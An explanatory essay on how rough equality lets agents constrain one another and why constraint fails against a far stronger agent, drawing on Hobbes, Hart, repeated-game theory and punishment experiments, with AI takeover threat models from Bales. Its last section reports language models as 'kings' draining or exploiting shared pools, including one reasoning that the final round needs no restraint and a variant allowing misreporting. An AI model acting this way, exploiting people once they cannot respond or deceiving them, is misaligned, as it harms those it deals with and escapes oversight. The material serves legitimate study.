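# How many roughly equal agents hold one another in check, and why this fails when one agent far exceeds the rest

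## Rough equality and what it means to constrain an agent

People of similar ability limit one another. Someone who steals from a neighbour risks being hit back, facing a crowd of angry neighbours, getting worse terms in the next bargain, or finding no one willing to trade. Philosophers, economists, anthropologists and political scientists have studied how these limits work and when they fail. These questions apply to any group of agents, where an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. They are hardest to answer when one agent is far more capable than the others. AI researchers ask them about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

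### Hobbes on natural equality

The classic argument comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he imagines people living without a government. He concedes that some are plainly stronger than others, but argues that the difference matters little because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger.

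For Hobbes, equality is a threshold that people meet when each can kill the other. He had given the reasoning earlier in *De Cive*, where he writes that people are equals if they can do equal things to each other, and that killing is the greatest thing anyone can do to anyone. The human body is brittle, and its strength and wisdom perish with it. A person twice as strong as the neighbours is therefore little safer while any of them can still come in the night with a knife.

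Hobbes's case for equality of mind is weaker. He argues in *Leviathan* that prudence is only experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time, and that almost everyone is satisfied with their own share of wisdom, which he takes as a sign that it is fairly divided. He sets science aside because very few people have it, "and but in few things". Kinch Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, reads such omissions as deliberate, because Hobbes wanted premises that hold generally, not universally, and left out what he thought too rare to matter. Hobbes's argument therefore does not cover an agent with a large lead in science across many fields.

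The plot and the alliance support equality separately, and they fail at different degrees of inequality. In the passage from *De Cive*, Hobbes relies on individual vulnerability alone. That support lasts until no weaker agent, acting alone, can gravely harm the stronger one by any method at any time. *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), contains the best-known reminder that human beings are far from that point, since even the strongest must sleep. Hart adds that this could have been otherwise. Some animals have shells that make them nearly immune to attack by their own kind, and some people might have been immensely stronger than others and better able to go without rest.

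Combining against a stronger agent fails under different conditions from attacking it alone. It fails when the others' joint strength is not enough or when they cannot join forces. A ruler with a loyal guard may have nothing to fear from any single subject but much to fear from a general rising. A giant who could beat the whole village while awake may still be killed in his sleep by one villager.

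An agent's lead over each of the others individually doesn't show whether they can constrain it together. Suppose nine agents have a strength of 1 each, a tenth has a strength of 4, and strengths add up in a fight. The tenth beats any three of the others together but loses to five. With a strength of 10, it beats all nine at once. It is then a preponderant agent, one stronger than every coalition (a set of agents who act together against others) that the rest can form and hold together. But if the nine quarrel so much that no more than three of them ever stay on the same side, a strength of 4 is enough to make the tenth preponderant.

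Hobbes argues that rough equality leads to conflict. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Since each distrusts the other, the reasonable course is to strike first and keep mastering others until no one left is powerful enough to be dangerous. But in *De Cive* Hobbes argues that a war among equals cannot end in victory, because the conqueror remains in so much danger that living to old age would be a miracle. Hoekstra likewise observes that inequalities exist in this condition but never settle into a stable hierarchy, because the stronger remain exposed to the weaker.

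In Hobbes's account, equality prevents anyone from gaining lasting mastery but does not lead people to restrain themselves. Hart draws a milder conclusion from the same fact. He argues that because nobody can dominate the rest for long, people have an obvious reason to accept a system of mutual forbearance and compromise, with organised punishment for those who benefit from its protection while breaking its rules. Whether roughly equal people fight or show restraint depends on what each expects the others to do.

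### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a game as consisting of two or more players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number expressing how much a player values an outcome. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

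Many writers have modelled Hobbes's natural condition as a prisoner's dilemma. With the encyclopedia's payoffs and Hobbes's choices, it looks like this, the row player's payoff coming first:

| | The other refrains | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Attack** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other refrains, an agent gets 3 by attacking and 2 by refraining; if the other attacks, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by refraining. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 they would get if both refrained. A penalty of more than 1 for attacking would make refraining the better choice, and in Hobbes's theory the sovereign imposes that penalty.

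Hoekstra warns that the model may be too simple. People who meet repeatedly can reward good conduct and punish bad, which might make cooperation pay without any sovereign. How much a later punishment matters to an agent depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values the next period compared with this one. At 0.9, a loss of 10 next period counts as a loss of 9 now. Hoekstra still doubts that repetition would be enough to make cooperation pay for Hobbes's people, because trust grows from dealings in which little is at stake, and in the natural condition the first encounter may be fatal, leaving no chance to respond in a second.

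A different game, the stag hunt, models how a coalition forms. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Sharing the stag is worth 2 to each, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, because in either case neither hunter gains by being the only one to switch. If hunting the stag represents joining a resistance and hunting hares represents staying at home, the second equilibrium is a group in which everyone stays at home even though they all know they would be better off if they all resisted.

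Agreeing beforehand helps only so far, because agents facing someone stronger than any of them usually have nothing to hold them to their promises, unless they have already built something that can. Hobbes made this point in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, where he wrote that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". Game theorists call a situation in which nothing forces players to keep their word a non-cooperative game, and one in which players can make binding agreements a cooperative game.

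### Capability and power

An agent's capability is what it can do, such as plan, persuade, build or fight. Its power is its ability to get its way when others resist. The two are easy to confuse because they often grow together.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales criticizes the argument that AI systems will gain power, that one party's power is another's weakness, and that humans will therefore lose. He distinguishes power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-to is close to capability, and one agent's gain in it need not be anyone's loss. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients who recover. Illegitimate power over someone, which Bales calls domination, always has a loser. The argument's conclusion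 does not follow because its first step concerns power-to and its second concerns power-over.

The same ambiguity runs through Hobbes. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, he defines a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good, which is power-to. But he then describes the greatest human power as the combined power of many people, united by consent. Sandra Field argues in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* that Hobbes first treated an individual's power as a set of natural faculties and later came to treat it as a capacity that society partly makes. On the later view, the same faculties give more or less power depending on who is willing to help, obey or resist.

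Bales describes how a more capable agent can still harm others, by taking resources they need or by changing the world in ways that leave less room for them. He distinguishes domination from two other harms that AI systems might do in this way: incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build decent day-to-day lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. The risk depends largely on the system's goals. A system with a small task to finish this afternoon has little use for the world's resources, whereas one whose goal is always to get more, over any stretch of time, might take whatever it can. In 2024, Bales thought the case for expecting such extreme goals and capabilities was speculative, and he left the matter unsettled.

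His most useful observation about constraint is that an AI system would have both the means and the motive to control people only within a middle range of power, which he calls a Goldilocks zone. A weaker system cannot gain power over humans, and a stronger one has little reason to want it, because it gains nothing from human labour and fears nothing from human anger. But a system above the zone could still deprive people of what they need to live without ordering anyone to do anything, and it would have lost one of its reasons for keeping them unharmed.

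### The condition for constraint

An agent is constrained when others can impose penalties or obstacles that make it do less of what it would otherwise do. The claim examined here is that an agent stays constrained as long as some coalition of the others can and will impose a penalty larger than the gain from misbehaving. Misbehaving means taking from the others or harming them in ways they would stop if they could.

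Write *G* for what the strong agent gains by misbehaving, *K* for the cost a coalition can impose on it, *q* for the chance, as the strong agent sees it, that the coalition forms and carries out the punishment, and *δ* for its discount factor if the punishment comes one period later. An agent that weighs expected costs against gains will hold back when

*δ* × *q* × *K* > *G*.

Suppose the gain from misbehaving is 10, the loss from punishment is 20 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the strong agent puts the chance of punishment at 0.8, it expects to lose 14.4 and behaves. If it puts the chance at 0.5, it expects to lose 9 and misbehaves, although the coalition is just as strong.

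Both sides of the inequality are measured in the strong agent's own payoffs. The condition therefore doesn't require comparing one player's payoffs with another's, which standard game theory has no way to do. But the loss must be large by the strong agent's own measure. For example, a boycott that ruins a shopkeeper may hardly affect a farmer who eats what the farm grows.

The condition also applies to each act separately. Bales describes a future in which humans hold weapons so destructive, and so well protected against a first strike, that AI systems decide that seizing the Earth is not worth the risk. The threat of retaliation does not stop those systems from taking the rest of the galaxy, and humanity has no say in what happens there.

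Hobbes wrote that no fixed number of allies is enough for security. The number needed is set "by comparison with the Enemy we feare", and it is sufficient when the enemy's advantage is not so conspicuous as to tempt him to attack. Deterrence therefore depends on what the enemy expects. A coalition that would win may still have to fight if the strong agent underestimates its strength.

Constraint can fail because the others are unable to impose a penalty. Hart argues that organised punishment depends on approximate equality. Without it, wrongdoers may be stronger than everyone who supports the law, and trying to punish them would be at least as dangerous as leaving them alone. Hobbes considers the extreme case in chapter 31 of *Leviathan*. He argues that people set up governments by consent because none of them could rule the rest by force, and that anyone "of Power Irresistible" would have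 had no reason not to rule at their own discretion. Hobbes used this argument to explain God's dominion over mankind, but it applies to any agent with irresistible power.

A coalition can also fail to constrain a strong agent because its members do not act together. Hobbes warns that when the members of a great multitude each follow their own judgement, they hinder one another until their strength comes to nothing, and a very few who agree together easily subdue them. A coalition has to hold together for as long as the strong agent might misbehave, but the alliance dissolves after a victory or once some members come to regard the common enemy as a friend.

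The remaining failure arises when the strong agent does not need the group. People constrain one another by withholding labour, trade, company and obedience, as well as by inflicting injury. A refusal hurts only an agent that wants what the others offer, and Bales's system above the Goldilocks zone does not. Such an agent may still be open to attack, and an agent that no army could defeat may still depend on others for food. Either attack or refusal can be enough to constrain a much stronger agent, but only if that agent would lose more from it than it would gain by misbehaving.

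### Why quiet is not evidence of constraint

When the strong and the weak live without open conflict, the weak may be holding the strong in check, or they may have given in. The absence of fights is therefore not a reliable test of the claim.

Hobbes defined war as a known disposition to fight, just as foul weather is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Well-armed rivals can therefore be in a state of war even during a truce. Fighting can also be absent because the weak have surrendered. Where some people are vastly stronger than others, Hart expects the weak to submit "on the best terms they could make" and to live under the protection of the strong. Several strong men might each gather a following, and the risk of defeat might keep an uneasy peace among them. The strong men would then constrain one another, much as states do in a balance of power, but their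 followers would constrain nobody. The followers would be in the position of David Hume's imagined creatures, who were too weak ever to make their resentment felt.

A strong agent is constrained when it does less than it would like because of what the others might do. If the others are the ones holding back because of what it might do, they are submitting to it. To tell which is happening, an observer has to find out what the strong agent would do if the others could no longer respond. Its good conduct so far does not answer this, since, as Bales points out, power over others exists whether or not anyone uses it.

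Hart notes that a dominant group can keep even a larger group in permanent inferiority, provided the rulers have the weapons, solidarity and discipline and their subjects cannot organise. In slave-owning societies, for example, the masters accepted rules of forbearance among themselves, and the slaves obeyed because they had, in Hart's words, "only things to fear".

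## Retaliation in repeated dealings

When two people expect to play the prisoner's dilemma with each other many times, each can respond in later rounds to what the other does now. The simplest such plan is permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other player cheats and then never cooperating with them again.

### The threshold for cooperation

Let *R* be the payoff each side gets per period when both cooperate, *T* the payoff from cheating a partner who cooperates, and *P* the payoff per period once both have stopped cooperating. An agent with discount factor *δ* that always cooperates gets *R* now, *δR* next period, *δ²R* the period after and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). An agent that cheats gets *T* once and *P* from then on, which adds up to *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

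*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*),

and multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

This is another form of the earlier condition for constraint. The gain from misbehaving is *T* − *R*, the punishment is a loss of *R* − *P* in every later period, and the agent is certain that the punishment will come.

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would earn a discounted total of 30 by cooperating and 14 by cheating, so it cooperates.

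If one player is strong enough to get 2.9 per period even under punishment, its threshold rises to 2/2.1, or about 0.95. At a discount factor of 0.9, it gets 30 from cooperating and 31.1 from cheating, so it cheats. The weaker player still gets 1 under punishment and has a threshold of 0.5, so at 0.9 the threat of retaliation deters only the weaker player. If the strong player gets 3 or more under punishment, it loses nothing by cheating and will cheat however patient it is.

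A bigger prize is less of a problem than a softer punishment. Raising *T* from 5 to 50 while *P* stays at 1 moves the threshold to 0.96, about as far as raising *P* from 1 to 2.9 does. But the threshold stays below 1 however large *T* becomes, so the threat still deters an agent that is patient enough, whereas it deters nobody once *P* reaches *R*.

### The folk theorem and the minmax payoff

In many games, the others can do more to punish a cheat than stop cooperating. At most, they can hold it to its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff they can impose when the agent makes its best reply to whatever they do together. In the prisoner's dilemma, as Manea notes in *Repeated Games* (2016), the minmax payoff is *P*, which each player already gets when both defect.

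The central result about repeated games is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the standard version for players who discount the future. If players are patient enough and can see what the others do, they can sustain any possible outcome that gives every player more than its minmax payoff. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that payoffs can vary separately, so that the group can reward one player without rewarding another. No equilibrium gives a player less than its minmax payoff, because the player could get at least that much by choosing its best reply to whatever the others do.

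A strong agent will therefore restrain itself only if doing so gives it at least its minmax payoff. Suppose it gets 3.5 when both sides defect, while the weaker player's payoffs are unchanged and include 0 for being cheated. The strong player will no longer accept constant cooperation, which gives each player 3. The two can still alternate between a period in which both cooperate and one in which the weaker player lets the strong one cheat, as a form of tribute. The strong player then averages 4 and the weaker one 1.5, which is better for both than permanent conflict, and a discount factor of 0.85 is enough to sustain the arrangement.

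The minmax payoff depends on what all the others can do jointly, so the punishment is weaker if only some of them take part. Suppose a strong agent has ten partners, and each one that refuses to deal with it lowers its payoff by 0.2 per period. If all ten refuse, its payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If only three refuse, its payoff falls to 2.4 and the threshold is 0.77. If only one refuses, the threshold is 0.91. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of this literature, describes a model by Hadfield and Weingast in which a seller deals with two buyers. A boycott by one buyer does not stop the seller from short-changing them, but a joint boycott does. An institution that publicly rules on the seller's conduct lets the buyers coordinate a joint boycott.

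The folk theorem shows that patient players could sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. Mutual attack in every period is also an equilibrium of the game.

### Detection, memory and a future

The threshold of 0.5 holds only if the victim always notices cheating. If each act of cheating has only a one in ten chance of being noticed, the expected punishment falls to a tenth and the threshold rises to 0.91. For the strong player who gets 2.9 under punishment, it rises to 0.995. Skill at hiding cheating and the strength to withstand punishment together raise the threshold more than either does alone, and a very capable agent may have both.

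Retaliation also requires the others to remember who cheated. Users of an online market can often leave and return under a new name, and Wolitzky points out that an established trader's prospects then never fall below a newcomer's. A new identity therefore guarantees the cheat a minimum payoff, as strength does. One remedy is to make newcomers accept poor terms until they have proved themselves, which lowers that minimum but also hurts honest newcomers.

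Finally, the parties must expect to keep dealing with each other. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, since no retaliation can follow. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning applies to a strong agent that knows when it will stop needing the others, even if it depends on them heavily until then. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that people often cooperate in long games with a known end. They show that a small chance that a player is "crazy", and will retaliate even when doing so harms that player, can sustain cooperation for most of a long game. This protects weak agents only if their retaliation would harm the strong one.

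### When the whole community retaliates

Villagers and traders change partners, so a cheat may never meet the same victim again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, extended the theory to this case, where others punish the cheat. He showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only what happened in their own meetings. Everyone starts by cooperating, but anyone who cheats or is cheated defects against every later partner. Defection then spreads through the population until it reaches the person who started it.

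Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* why a victim may not gain by retaliating under Kandori's scheme. A victim who has just met the first cheat believes that almost everyone else is still cooperating. Continuing to cooperate slows the spread of cheating and keeps more good partners for later. Kandori's scheme overcomes this only if cooperating with a cheat harms the victim greatly, and the harm required becomes implausibly large as the population grows. Glenn Ellison's 1994 solution was to soften the punishment with occasional amnesties. The first cheat then loses just enough from the spread of cheating to be deterred, and once it has begun, a victim has little to gain by trying to contain it. Amnesties also let a community recover from rare mistakes, whereas in the original scheme a single mistake eventually ends cooperation for everybody.

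Neither version works if some people never cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that anonymous players cannot cooperate in large groups if some of them may be like this. Wolitzky explains that one more defector among many barely changes what anyone sees, so an ordinary member can defect without making things noticeably worse for itself. Letting members recognise one another helps little if any given pair rarely meets. Gossip helps a great deal because it spreads news about everyone. Kandori's second main result concerns labels, such as a reputation or a licence, that travel with each agent and change with its conduct. A useful record shows both what the agent did and what others did to it, because otherwise someone who punished a cheat looks like a cheat.

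People seem to cooperate more than the most pessimistic of these results suggest. Camera and Casari found that anonymous strangers in the laboratory could sustain cooperation, and that most of them punished selectively instead of punishing everyone. Selectivity matters when the offender is strong. If universal defection leaves a strong agent with a payoff of 2.9 and everyone else with 1, punishing that agent by letting defection spread through the group hurts the punishers badly and the agent very little.

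### Who pays for the punishment

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a player loses nothing by retaliating, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who defects. Agents who fight or boycott a strong agent usually do lose something, so they need a reason to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin propose punishing anyone who fails to punish and, in larger groups, rewarding those who did their part. But every such threat needs a further threat behind it, and Manea notes that incentives of this kind are impossible if the punisher and the target have identical payoffs.

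Members of a group would also rather leave the punishing to others. Suppose that deterring a bully is worth 3 to each villager, that a villager who helps loses 1, and that each helper raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Helping gains a villager 0.3 on average, which is less than the 1 lost, so nobody helps, although all would be better off if everyone did. Researchers call someone who cooperates but doesn't help punish a second-order free rider.

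Punishers can lose even more when their target can strike back. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, tested this with groups of four students. Each student received 20 units per round and chose how many to put into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 for each unit. Students could then pay to reduce one another's income. In a control session with changing partners, where targets could not respond, this option raised average contributions from 6.9 to 10.4 units. In three sessions where targets could retaliate, contributions rose in two and fell in one, and the averages stayed between 2.5 and 6.8. Targets retaliated against only a quarter of the 136 punishments, but the threat made people less willing to punish.

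*Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 336 students, some deciding alone and others in teams of three. Punishment did not significantly raise contributions in either format when targets could punish back. Students who had punished low contributors were punished in return about as much as those who had punished generous ones, and the teams' chat logs show that anger drove much of this retaliation. A target may therefore retaliate even when it gains nothing, which gives would-be punishers good reason to be afraid.

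The effect is not universal. Andrighetto et al. found in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* that when group members could talk to one another, contributions were higher whether or not targets could retaliate. eBay once let buyers and sellers rate each other, and sellers often answered a bad rating with one of their own. Wolitzky reports that in 2008 the company stopped sellers from rating buyers in this way, probably because of this retaliation. Such a ban requires someone with authority over both sides. In all these laboratory experiments, the players were equally able to hurt one another, so the reluctance to punish appeared even without a much stronger target to fear.

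### When one group punishes harder

*Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) models punishment between two unequal groups, A and B, in a large population. Five people drawn at random from the whole population each decide whether to pay 1 into a common pool, which multiplies contributions by *r* and shares the result equally. Contributors then pay to fine the non-contributors they meet, but only those from the other group. Over time, people copy whichever behaviour has been paying better.

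Universal defection is always stable in this model. Universal contribution is stable only if, in both groups, a member who stopped contributing would expect fines larger than the saving. Contributing costs 1 and returns *r*/5 to the contributor, so the saving is 1 − *r*/5. If A makes up a share *α* of the population, a defector from A meets on average 4(1 − *α*) members of B. The two conditions are

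4(1 − *α*) × (B's fine) > 1 − *r*/5 and 4*α* × (A's fine) > 1 − *r*/5.

Both conditions must hold, so harsher punishment by A cannot make up for weak punishment by B. If B punishes too weakly to deter A, then A escapes control, however harshly A punishes B.

In the paper's main comparison, *r* is 3, group A makes up 40 per cent of the population, and three quarters of A and two thirds of group B contribute at the start. If each group fines the other 0.4, everyone ends up contributing. If B can fine only 0.2, everyone ends up defecting from the same starting point, even though A now gives up less to punish.

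Feng and colleagues' formulas support a weaker claim than their conclusion that unfair punishment inevitably ends in collapse. With B's fine at 0.2, a defector from A still expects to lose 0.48 and save 0.4, so universal contribution remains stable once the population reaches it, but reaching it is harder. With three quarters of A contributing, the share of B that must contribute to tip the population towards cooperation rises from 61 to 87 per cent. Universal contribution stops being stable only when B's fine drops below about 0.17.

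Numbers can make up for weak individual fines, because a defector from A pays the sum of the fines from every B it meets. By the same formulas, with fines of 0.4 from A and 0.2 from B, universal contribution requires *r* above 2.6 when A is 30 per cent of the population and above 3.4 when A is 60 per cent, because fewer members of B are left to punish A. The agents in the model copy success without looking ahead, and they never retaliate when fined. If a strong group did retaliate, B's members would lose more each time they imposed a fine, and some would stop.

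## Experiments that give one player more power

Researchers can study how power affects a group by giving one member more of it and comparing the result with a group of equals. Economists have done this with students, and researchers have begun to do it with AI systems. The stronger player can take more than the other players in some experiments and punish more harshly in others.

### The power to take what others leave

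Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, put 280 students from two American universities into anonymous groups of four that played once. Some groups shared a pool of $120. Every $3 that a player withdrew paid that player $1, and the four split whatever remained equally. Withdrawing $3 therefore lowered each of the four shares by 75 cents but left the player who withdrew it 25 cents ahead. The group earned $120 if nobody withdrew anything and $40 if all four withdrew the maximum of $30 each.

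In nine groups, everyone chose at the same time. In eight, a "boss" chose last, after seeing the others' choices, but faced the same $30 limit. In another 19, a "king" chose last and could take everything that remained.

Choosing last made little difference by itself. Groups with a boss did about as well as groups of equals, and the small gap between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). Groups with a king did much worse than both (p below 0.01). The kings withdrew an average of $18.16 beyond the $30 limit on everyone else, or about $48 in all. On these averages, a king earned about $22, each of the other players about $11, and the whole group about $55.

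Some of the loss came before the king made any choice. The other players, whom Cox and colleagues call peasants, left an average of $13.41 of their $30 in the pool, significantly less than players in groups of equals did. They had good reason to expect that a king would take whatever they left.

A second set of games had the same possible payoffs but a different starting point. Each player began with $10 of their own and could put money into a fund, which tripled it and split it four ways. Kings could take the others' contributions, but on average they took only 63 cents. Cox and colleagues explain the contrast with the first set by reciprocity. A contribution to an empty fund looks generous because it leaves the king better off than at the start, while a withdrawal from a full pool looks selfish because it leaves the king worse off, even if the same amount remains for the king to take. If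 they are right, how players use unchecked power depends partly on how they interpret the others' conduct. The evidence for the contrast is a little weaker than the published p-value of 0.04 suggests. After noticing the contrast, the experimenters doubled the number of king groups to guard against a fluke, but adding data after seeing a result makes chance findings more likely.

Players in a single round cannot use the retaliation that sustains cooperation in repeated games. Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024), in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, had groups play several rounds in which one member saw the others' choices and could take what they had contributed or left in the common pool. These groups still did worse than groups of equals, and the loss was again greater when they started with a common pool. The weaker players earned less than the strong one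 in the pool game, but not in the contribution game.

### The power to punish

*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) tested whether a group benefits when one player can punish harder than the rest. Groups of four played a common-project game in which players could pay to punish one another. Each unit spent on punishment took more than one unit from the target, and in some groups it took the most when one particular member was the punisher. The experimenters compared four of these unequal arrangements with two equal ones, allowing for the average strength of punishment to separate the effect of concentrating power in one player from the effect of increasing the total.

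Nikiforakis and colleagues saw reasons to expect either outcome. A strong punisher might discipline free riders without help, so the group would not get stuck with everyone waiting for somebody else to do it. But the strong player would also have less to fear from the others and might stop contributing, and those who contribute only when others do might then stop too. The group's success would also depend on whether one person was willing to enforce the rules.

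Unequal groups cooperated as well as equal ones and were just as efficient. Strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, but punished more and earned more. However, unlike in the counter-punishment experiments, players never learned who had punished them, so punishers did not have to fear retaliation.

In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015), Bone, Wallace and colleagues allowed players to retaliate. They had 120 people play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 50 rounds, without telling them exactly when the game would end. Each player earned 1 unit if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator lost 2. Players could also sit out a round. After each round that both had played, either could spend 1 unit to fine the other, which took away 4 units if the punisher was strong and 1 if weak.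 Everyone played one game with a partner of their own type and one with a partner of the other type.

Cheating a cooperator gained a player 2 units, which a strong partner's fine more than cancelled but a weak partner's fine did not. Strong players in mixed pairs still cooperated in 78 per cent of the rounds that both sides played, and their weak partners in 77 per cent. The strong players probably did so because a weak partner could also respond to cheating by no longer cooperating. Extra power to punish did not make strong players less dependent on their partners' cooperation, since losing it reduced both players' payoffs equally. The retaliation threshold was therefore the same for both, a discount factor of about 0.67.

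Cooperation varied somewhat with the strength of both players. Strong players cooperated in 84 per cent of rounds with strong partners and 78 per cent with weak ones. Weak players cooperated in 77 per cent of rounds with strong partners and 70 per cent with weak ones. But actual fines did not make cheaters noticeably more likely to resume cooperating. After cheating a cooperative weak partner, strong players returned to cooperation 59 per cent of the time if the partner let it pass and 61 per cent if the partner fined them. Between two strong players, a fine lowered that rate from 71 to 22 per cent.

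Bone and colleagues expected strong players to punish weak ones without retaliation, as happens among cleaner fish, where the larger males punish females and the females do not strike back. But weak players retaliated in 21 per cent of the cases where they had the chance, while no one retaliated against a weak partner. These rates are rough because they come from only 107 opportunities across all the pairings. Weak players also sat out 19 per cent of rounds with a strong partner, compared with 12 per cent with a weak one. Bone and colleagues suggest one possible reason for this resistance: when a fine costs its target four times what it costs the punisher, people see it as an attempt to get ahead and do not accept it as fair correction.

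Both players in these pairs gained equally from cooperating. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* suggests that this matters. In its evolutionary models, cooperation declined as power became more unequal, and the paper concludes that reciprocity needs a fairly even division of the gains. It may therefore be easier to cooperate with a strong player who can punish harder than with one who can also claim most of the gains.

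### Language models as bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted the boss and king games for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Four copies of one model shared a pool of 120 for up to 12 rounds. Each round used Cox and colleagues' payoff formula, and the three weaker agents could again withdraw at most 30 each. After every round, the remainder doubled, up to a ceiling of 120, so the agents could take 60 per round from a full pool indefinitely, or 15 each. If less than 12 remained, the pool collapsed and the game ended. In another version, the king saw the pool's true size at the start of each round and announced a figure to the others, who knew it might be false.

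Borah ran each version five times with each of 11 models. The table shows how many of the five pools lasted all 12 rounds. The first six models are those in the study's main comparison.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
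| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the main comparison, the survival rate fell by an average of 53 per cent with a boss, 77 per cent with a king and 87 per cent with a king who could misreport, compared with the same model's rate among equals. A king also lowered survival in the other five models, but a boss had almost no effect, with 22 of their 25 pools surviving. Most of these models therefore managed about as well as Cox and colleagues' students when there was a limit on what the strong member could take.

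Some models were exceptions to the averages, so having a king does not affect every group the same way. GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool going in every ordinary king run. GPT-5 did so in every boss run but in no king run.

The 55 runs per version are a smaller sample than they appear, because Borah set the models to give their most probable reply each time, and repeated runs often came out nearly the same. Llama's pool, for example, lasted exactly two rounds in all five of its king runs. Five runs like these are closer to one observation than to five groups of people. Making the replies more random made little difference in the two models Borah tried it on. GPT-4o saved four pools out of five at the two highest settings, and GPT-4o-mini still saved none. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels also changed little, so those two models were probably not just acting out a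 stock character. All 11 models date from before the middle of 2026, and much stronger ones may play differently.

Borah also compares the kings' first withdrawals with those of human kings. The human kings in Cox and colleagues' experiment withdrew about $48, and Llama's kings, at $60, came closest among the six models compared. GPT-4o's kings took far less, at $17.40. Borah calls GPT-4o the closest match because he misreads $18.16, the amount the human kings took beyond the $30 limit, as their full withdrawal. The comparison is weak evidence about the models' character, because the human kings played once and had no future pool to protect.

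### What drained the pools

Most of these collapses hurt the strong player as well as the weak ones. Suppose each peasant withdraws 12, as GPT-4o's peasants usually did, leaving 84 in the pool. A king who takes all of it earns 28, and the game ends. A king who takes 24 earns 23 and leaves 60, which grows back to 120. If it does this for 11 rounds and takes everything in the twelfth, it earns 281, about ten times what it would earn by emptying the pool at once. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 per cent of what was available to them and ended every game in the first round, with earnings of about 25.

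In a separate test, Borah asked six of the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and following a sustainable plan that would yield more over several rounds. All six chose the sustainable plan at least 92 per cent of the time, but they failed to act this way when they held the king's position. A more capable king would presumably make this mistake less often, so the collapses are poor evidence of what a highly capable agent would do with the same power.

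GPT-4o's kings came much closer to intelligent self-interest. They withdrew modest amounts, about 15 a round in the later rounds, then took about 75 in the last. One king's written reasoning in that final round began, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability". In earlier rounds, the peasants could have punished this king only by running down the pool, and the king held back only while it could still benefit from the pool's regrowth.

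A pool can also survive while the boss exploits the workers. With GPT-5, the boss repeatedly withdrew about 30 a round, the most the rules allowed. The three workers took only about 9 each, which brought the total to 57, just under what a full pool could sustain. The boss earned about 26 a round and each worker about 19. These pools count as successes, but they survived because the workers took less to offset the boss's withdrawals, which is submission rather than constraint by the earlier test.

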